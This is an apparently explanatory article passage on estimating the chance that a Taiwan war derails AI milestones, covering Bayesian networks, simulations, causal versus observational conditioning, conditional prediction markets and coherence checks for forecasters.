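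The November wording comes closer to including war, because an invasion of Taiwan would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI. But the new dates are based mainly on extrapolating recent progress at AI companies, and those trends do not include a war. Accounting for war makes little difference for a deadline at the end of 2027. If the chance of war by then is 3%, and any such war would prevent the milestone from being reached on time, a 60% forecast that ignores war would fall only to about 58%.

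A forecaster has to avoid counting the risk of war twice for later deadlines. In the August update, the model's probability of an automated coder was 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, lowered these to 60% and 80% because he felt they were overconfident, and he listed "unknown unknowns" as one factor. Someone who makes a similar cut to allow for surprises may already have included some of the risk of war.

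Forecasters could use the AI Futures model to study directly how a war would affect AI progress. Since August it has simulated the leading company's training runs, partly to test policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. Forecasters could enter the compute lost in a blockade or an invasion in the same way and see how much the forecast date of each milestone changes.

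## How to build the joint forecast

A forecaster can combine the separate links into one probability by estimating war and delay once for each state of chip production, then weighting the results by how likely each state is. In a world that is on track to reach an AI milestone by the deadline,

P(derailment) = Σ P(c | on track) × P(war | c) × P(delay past deadline | war, c).

Here c is the state of production, either concentrated or dispersed. The vertical bar means "given", and Σ adds the results for the two states. The estimates of war and delay are also conditional on the world being on track for the milestone, but the formula omits this condition for readability.

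The first term is the one the critic found missing from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 forecast.

### The network behind the formula

The formula is a short version of a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The same arrows can go in a table:

| Variable | Variables with arrows into it |
|---|---|
| Rivalry between the United States and China | None |
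| AI progress | None |
| Location of chip production | Rivalry, AI progress |
| War | Rivalry, AI progress, location |
| Compute lost | War, location |
| Length of the delay | Compute lost |
| Derailment | Length of the delay, AI progress |

The arrow from location to war is the war-risk link, and the arrow from location to compute lost is the damage link. AI progress affects derailment because it determines when the milestone would be reached without a war, and therefore how much slack there is before the deadline.

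Pearl (2013) explains in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* that the joint probability of all the variables in a Bayesian network is the product of each variable's probability given the variables with arrows into it. A forecaster who knows how much compute a war removed can therefore estimate the delay without considering where the fabs were. If war would also delay AI in other ways, such as by causing a depression, the network also needs an arrow directly from war to delay.

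The order of the estimates is partly for convenience. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* mentions in a footnote that one could estimate the growth of chip production given that nothing derails it, instead of the chance of derailment given that growth. Here it is easier to start with the location of production, because a war changes it by closing fabs.

### A worked example

The concentrated row below uses the 2023 forecast's figures for war and delay. The other inputs are invented.

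| State | Chance of this state | Chance of war | Chance that war causes derailment | Derailment in this state | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 40% | 40% | 75% | 30% | 12.0% |
| Dispersed | 60% | 40% | 30% | 12% | 7.2% |
| Total | 100% | | | | 19.2% |

Someone who gives scaled-up production a 60% chance of being dispersed should therefore put the chance of derailment by war at 19.2% rather than 30%. The war factor in the 2023 forecast would then rise from 70% to about 81%, raising the total from 0.40% to 0.46%. For the more optimistic forecaster, whose other nine factors multiply to 80%, the total would rise from 56% to 65%.

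A 60% chance of dispersal is plausible only for a distant deadline such as 2043. The chance of dispersal by the end of 2029 might be 5%. With the same figures for war and delay, the result would then be 29.1%, and splitting the forecast would be of little use.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Input | Lower value | Derailment | Higher value | Derailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
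| Chance of dispersal (60%) | 30% | 24.6% | 80% | 15.6% |
| Chance of war in both states (40%) | 20% | 9.6% | 60% | 28.8% |
| Chance that war causes derailment if concentrated (75%) | 50% | 15.2% | 90% | 21.6% |
| Chance that war causes derailment if dispersed (30%) | 10% | 14.4% | 50% | 24.0% |

The chance of war has the largest effect over these ranges, and it is also the hardest input to estimate precisely.

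### How much extra war risk dispersal can bear

The example gives both states the same chance of war. If dispersal makes war more likely, a forecaster has to set the extra wars against the smaller damage from each. Write w for the chance of war in each state. Dispersal reduces derailment as long as

w(dispersed) × 0.30 < w(concentrated) × 0.75,

which means that

w(dispersed) ÷ w(concentrated) < 0.75 ÷ 0.30 = 2.5.

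Dispersing chip production could double the chance of war and still make derailment less likely. If the chance of war is 20% with concentrated production, it would have to exceed 50% with dispersed production for dispersal to make derailment more likely. If the chance with concentrated production is 40%, the break-even point is 100%, so dispersal can't make derailment more likely with these inputs.

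The ratio applies to the chance of war over the whole period, not to the yearly rate. Multiplying the 2023 forecast's yearly rate by 2.5 raises its twenty-year chance of war only from 40% to 73%, because the forecast counts only the first war.

The result depends heavily on the estimates of delay. If we replace the 75% with Sanders's rough 50/50 for the loss of TSMC, the break-even ratio falls to 1.7. If the deadline were so tight that any war would cause derailment wherever the fabs were, the ratio would be 1, and any increase in war risk would make derailment more likely. But concentration probably has only a small effect on the chance of war, in either direction, so dispersal most likely reduces the risk of derailment even with a ratio of 1.7. A government would also have to consider the other losses from a war, which depend much less on where the fabs are.

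### The error from multiplying averages

It is tempting to multiply the average chance of war by the average loss of compute. Suppose that production has a 40% chance of being concentrated, and that a war removes 90% of new compute in a concentrated world and 40% in a dispersed one. The average loss is then 60%. If war has a 10% chance in the concentrated world and a 20% chance in the dispersed one, the true expected loss is

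0.4 × 10% × 90% + 0.6 × 20% × 40% = 8.4%.

The average chance of war is 16%, and multiplying it by the average loss gives 9.6%, which is too high. Swapping the two war risks swaps the two answers:

| War risk if concentrated | War risk if dispersed | Average war risk | Product of the averages | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 16% | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 14% | 8.4% | 9.6% |

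The shortcut ignores the tendency of wars to happen in the less damaging state, or in the more damaging one. With two states, the amount it misses is

chance of one state × chance of the other × difference in war risk × difference in loss,

or 0.4 × 0.6 × 10% × 50% = 1.2 percentage points. The error disappears if either the war risk or the loss is the same in both states. The shortcut would therefore have given the right 19.2% in the earlier example, where the chance of war was 40% throughout.

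A forecaster who has only an overall chance of war can calculate the expected loss correctly by averaging the loss over wars instead of over all futures. In the first row of the table, a quarter of the wars happen in the concentrated world (4 of the 16 percentage points). The average loss in a war is therefore 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 40% = 52.5%, and the expected loss is 16% × 52.5% = 8.4%.

### Adding time

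The formula treats the state of production as fixed, but new fabs open in a particular year and a war may come before or after. A simulation can handle this by going through many possible futures one year at a time:

```
repeat 100,000 times:
    draw due, the year the milestone arrives without a war
    draw opening, the year production becomes dispersed
    for each year from 2027 to due:
        state = concentrated if year < opening, otherwise dispersed
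        if a random number from 0 to 1 is below war_risk[state, year]:
            if due + delay[state] is after the deadline:
                add 1 to derailments
            end this run
divide derailments by 100,000
```

In an invented case, the deadline is the end of 2036 and the milestone is equally likely to be due at the end of any year from 2027 to 2036. The new fabs open at the start of 2032. A war that begins before then delays the milestone by three years, and a later war delays it by one. With a 5% risk of war each year, the chance that war derails the milestone by pushing it past the deadline is 8.5%. It would be 11.1% if production stayed concentrated throughout and 4.0% if it were dispersed from the start. Opening the fabs halfway through the period provides a little over a third of the benefit of dispersing production from the start, because most of the wars that could cause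 derailment begin before the fabs open.

The timing of the risk matters too. All three cases below have the same 40% chance of war by the deadline:

| Yearly war risk, 2027–2031 | Yearly war risk, 2032–2036 | Chance of derailment |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 8.5% |
| 7% | 3% | 10.1% |

The last row is what a forecaster would expect if the move abroad gave China a reason to attack early.

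This version assumes that a fab nearly finished when war breaks out does nothing to shorten the delay. If the delay instead ends a year after the fabs open and lasts at most three years, the chance of derailment falls from 8.5% to 8.1%. A war that begins in 2031, for example, would then cause a two-year delay. But a war could also hold up the new fabs, which need Taiwanese engineers and parts. If every war before 2032 caused a five-year delay for that reason, the chance would rise to 13.1%. A forecaster who is unsure about unfinished fabs should therefore worry more about underestimating the chance of derailment than overestimating it.

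Each run of the simulation should draw the pace of AI progress first and base both the milestone date and the opening date on it, rather than drawing the two dates independently. Fast progress brings the milestone forward and also gives chipmakers money to build abroad. A run that starts with a tense rivalry should have a higher risk of war. It should usually also have an earlier or later move abroad, depending on how the forecaster expects companies and governments to respond to tension.

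### Learning that production has dispersed and causing it to disperse

The chance of war "if production disperses" can mean either the chance after learning that production has dispersed, written P(war | dispersed), or the chance after someone deliberately disperses it, which Pearl writes as P(war | do(dispersed)). In his barometer example, a low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but someone who forces the needle down learns nothing about the weather.

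Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, show how to treat such actions in a network. Someone who sees a garden sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but not if they turned it on themselves. The calculation for turning it on therefore first deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler. For chips, a forecaster would delete the arrows from rivalry and AI progress to the location of production and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

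In the earlier example of 200 futures, half were tense, with a 30% chance of war, and half were calm, with a 10% chance. War was more common when production was dispersed (25% against 17%) only because more of those futures were tense. If a government dispersed production regardless of tension, the chance of war would be

P(war | do(dispersed)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%,

and it would also be 20% if the government kept production concentrated. With the same 75% and 30% chances that a war causes derailment, the results are:

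| | Derailment if concentrated | Derailment if dispersed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the state | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5 points |
| Causing the state | 15% | 6% | 9 points |

A scenario forecast needs the first row, because the forecaster is predicting dispersal rather than causing it, and the dispersed futures will include whatever tension usually accompanies dispersal. Since 40% of the 200 futures are dispersed, the forecast is 0.4 × 7.5% + 0.6 × 12.5% = 10.5%. A policy choice needs the second row. A government that used the first row to decide on subsidies would think that dispersal lowers the chance of derailment by 5 percentage points, when in this example it lowers it by 9.

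The gap can be much larger. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an example where a hidden cause fully determines two events. Observing one event makes the other certain, but deliberately causing it does not change the other's probability.

Learning where fabs are located and causing them to be there give the same probability of war if the forecaster holds the right background variables fixed. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) states that these variables must block every "back-door path" between location and war. Such a path begins with an arrow into location, so it links location to war through something other than location's effects. In the network above, holding rivalry and AI progress fixed would be enough. In reality, the forecaster would probably have to hold other variables fixed too, such as secret intelligence about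 China's plans, which might lead Washington to push for new fabs.

How a government moves production may also matter. A tariff that angers Beijing and a quiet contract with TSMC could lead to the same number of fabs in Arizona but different chances of war. A policy model should include the policy's own effect on the chance of war separately, since it would occur even if the fabs were never built.

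### Questions that supply the inputs

None of the usual forecasts of war or AI gives these inputs directly, so a forecaster has to ask for them. Suitable questions could look like this:

| Input | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Chance of dispersal on track | If the world's AI compute grows at least a hundredfold by the end of 2031, will at least half of the capacity for every production stage be outside Taiwan? |
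| Chance of war in each state | If at least half is outside Taiwan at the end of 2031, will China invade between 2032 and 2036? What if less than half is? |
| Chance of derailment given war | If China invades in those years, will the milestone arrive after the deadline, in each of the two states? |

The second question measures where chips are produced before the war can start. If both parts covered the same years, a war that closed Taiwan's fabs would leave most of the surviving capacity elsewhere, so production would count as dispersed. Forecasters would then link dispersal with war because the war had caused the dispersal.

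The third question will rarely resolve, because it requires both dispersal and war. If dispersal has a 30% chance and war has a 20% chance whether or not supply disperses, the chance of both is only 6%. Forecasts could go unscored for years, so estimates of the compute lost and the resulting delay will have to come mostly from models.

A forecaster can sometimes calculate one of a pair of conditional forecasts from the other. Dynomight's blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) does this with Manifold markets on the war in Ukraine. In those markets, the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in 2022 was 6%, the chance that NATO would declare a no-fly zone was 5%, and the chance of nuclear use given a no-fly zone was 18%. The chance of both was therefore 0.9%, which leaves a 5.1% chance of nuclear use without a no-fly zone. Dividing that by the 95% chance of no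 no-fly zone gives a 5.4% chance of nuclear use if NATO didn't declare one. The same method gives the chance of war without dispersal from the overall chance of war, the chance of dispersal, and the chance of war given dispersal.

Dynomight also warns against reading the 18% and 5.4% as the effect of a no-fly zone. Declaring one might have been dangerous in itself, or might have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. According to the post *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, such markets are about "worlds where thing happens", not about what happens if someone makes it happen.

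### Conditional markets and their selection problem

In a conditional market, traders bet on what will happen if a condition is met, and get their money back if it isn't. Suppose the condition is that chip production disperses. A price of 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if war occurs then suggests a 25% chance of war given dispersal. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to guide decisions, an idea known as futarchy. Traders would bet on outcomes with and without new fabs, and the government would choose the option with the better outcome according to market prices.

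Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices can be badly wrong for this purpose, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. When trading ends, the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. To make money, traders should pay more for coin B, even though it is slightly less likely to land heads, because if it turns out to be the kind that always lands tails, other traders will push its price down and the bets on it will be refunded.

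*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that a Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, set up this market and that coin B's price rose to 90%. It calls the test artificial because traders knew the exact odds and the organisers revealed the truth about coin B before trading ended. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both this case and a variant with a surprise ending produce biased prices. He attributes the bias to new information that appears after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade and announcing decisions just before making them, so that little can be learned in between.

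The same sequence could easily arise with chips. Suppose Washington subsidises new fabs mainly when its intelligence about China is alarming. A prediction market on war, conditional on the subsidies, would then have a high price even if the subsidies did nothing to provoke a war. A scenario forecast can use that price, because war really is more likely in futures with the subsidies. The price would mislead only someone who used it to decide whether to subsidise the fabs.

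Choosing at random would remove the bias. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a decision rule with some randomness can reward honest forecasts where a fixed rule often can't. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a cheap way to do this when checking scientific studies. If each study has a 5% chance of being checked, the organisers pay twenty times the usual amount on winning bets about the checked studies, so traders have a reason to take every study seriously. But no government will choose the location of its chip industry at random. Dynomight mentions another of Hanson's ideas, a market whose bets count only if a vote is nearly tied, so that the result is almost random. A close vote on a subsidy bill might qualify, but a single bill would probably move too little production to change the state of the world.

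Conditional markets also give traders only a weak reason to correct mistakes. Suppose a contract on war given dispersal costs 50 cents and a trader is sure it is worth 80. The expected profit is 60% if production disperses. If dispersal has only a 20% chance, the expected profit falls to 12%, which over eight years is about 1.4% a year, less than the trader would earn in a savings account.

### Conditional trees

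Structured interviews are another way to get the inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute developed an interview method based on conditional trees, which are simplified Bayesian networks. Each tree starts from an outcome and works back to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The links need not be causal, so the method suits a scenario forecast better than a policy choice.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Conditional Trees* on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts). Most interviews lasted about an hour, and people grasped the basic idea in around ten minutes. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then rated some of them by how much they expected the answers to change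 their forecast of extinction.

For events by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = .025). For events between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favors the new questions because the team had chosen most of them for their high scores in a quick first round, while the websites' questions were the ones that the most people answered. The ratings also measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, which doesn't show that they would become more accurate.

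The idea carries over well to chips. In the worked example, learning where production will be would move a 19.2% forecast of derailment to 30% or 12%, an average change of 8.6 percentage points. Learning whether war will happen would move it to 48% or 0%, an average change of 23 points. War is the more informative event, but location is the one that people can watch for years in advance. (These averages are a simpler measure than the one McCaslin and colleagues used.)

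Each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of scenarios to estimate. McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to their four best questions. A chip forecast with yes-or-no questions about rivalry, fabs, packaging and war would also need sixteen. It makes sense to combine fabs and packaging into one question about the state of production, which cuts the number to eight.

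Other projects offer simpler formats. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the extinction question together with four of the intermediate events, each as a conditional pair. A workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, began by describing four possible worlds in 2030. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people who disagree put their own probabilities into someone else's model. Two forecasters using the same chip network could then see whether they disagree about war, dispersal or delay.

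### Checks for coherence and double counting

The conditional forecasts of war, weighted by the chance of each condition, must average to the overall forecast. Suppose the overall chance of war is 40%, production has a 60% chance of dispersing, and a forecaster raises the chance of war if it disperses to 50%. War with dispersed production accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points. The other 10 must come from futures where production stays concentrated, so the chance of war in those futures is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The chance of derailment then falls from 19.2% to 16.5%. If the forecaster forgot to lower the chance of war under concentration, the chance of derailment would seem to rise to 21%.

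McCaslin and colleagues built a simpler check into their survey. The chance of an event can't be lower than the chance that it happens together with a particular condition. If dispersal has a 60% chance and war has a 60% chance given dispersal, war must have at least a 36% chance overall, so an overall forecast of 30% is too low. The survey prompted anyone whose answers broke this rule to revise them.

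Forecasters can also easily count the risk of war twice. If an AI forecast of 60% already allows for war, multiplying it by the 81% from the worked example wrongly lowers it to 48%. A forecaster also counts war twice by lowering the chance that companies scale up chip production to allow for war, then applying the war factor as well. A separate factor for depressions should cover only those that would happen without a derailing war.

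A forecaster may count the same danger twice when estimating the chance of war. Published forecasts of war already average over tense and calm futures, so a forecaster shouldn't raise them just because the United States and China are rivals. Raising them is reasonable only if worlds on track for the milestone are more dangerous than average, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed.

A forecast can also overstate the benefit of dispersal. If a forecaster's 75% chance that a war causes derailment already assumes that some new fabs might be running abroad, it is an average over the concentrated and dispersed states. Using it for the concentrated state and a lower figure for the dispersed state would count the benefit of those fabs twice. The forecaster should first estimate the chance that a war causes derailment if almost every leading-edge chip still comes from Taiwan.
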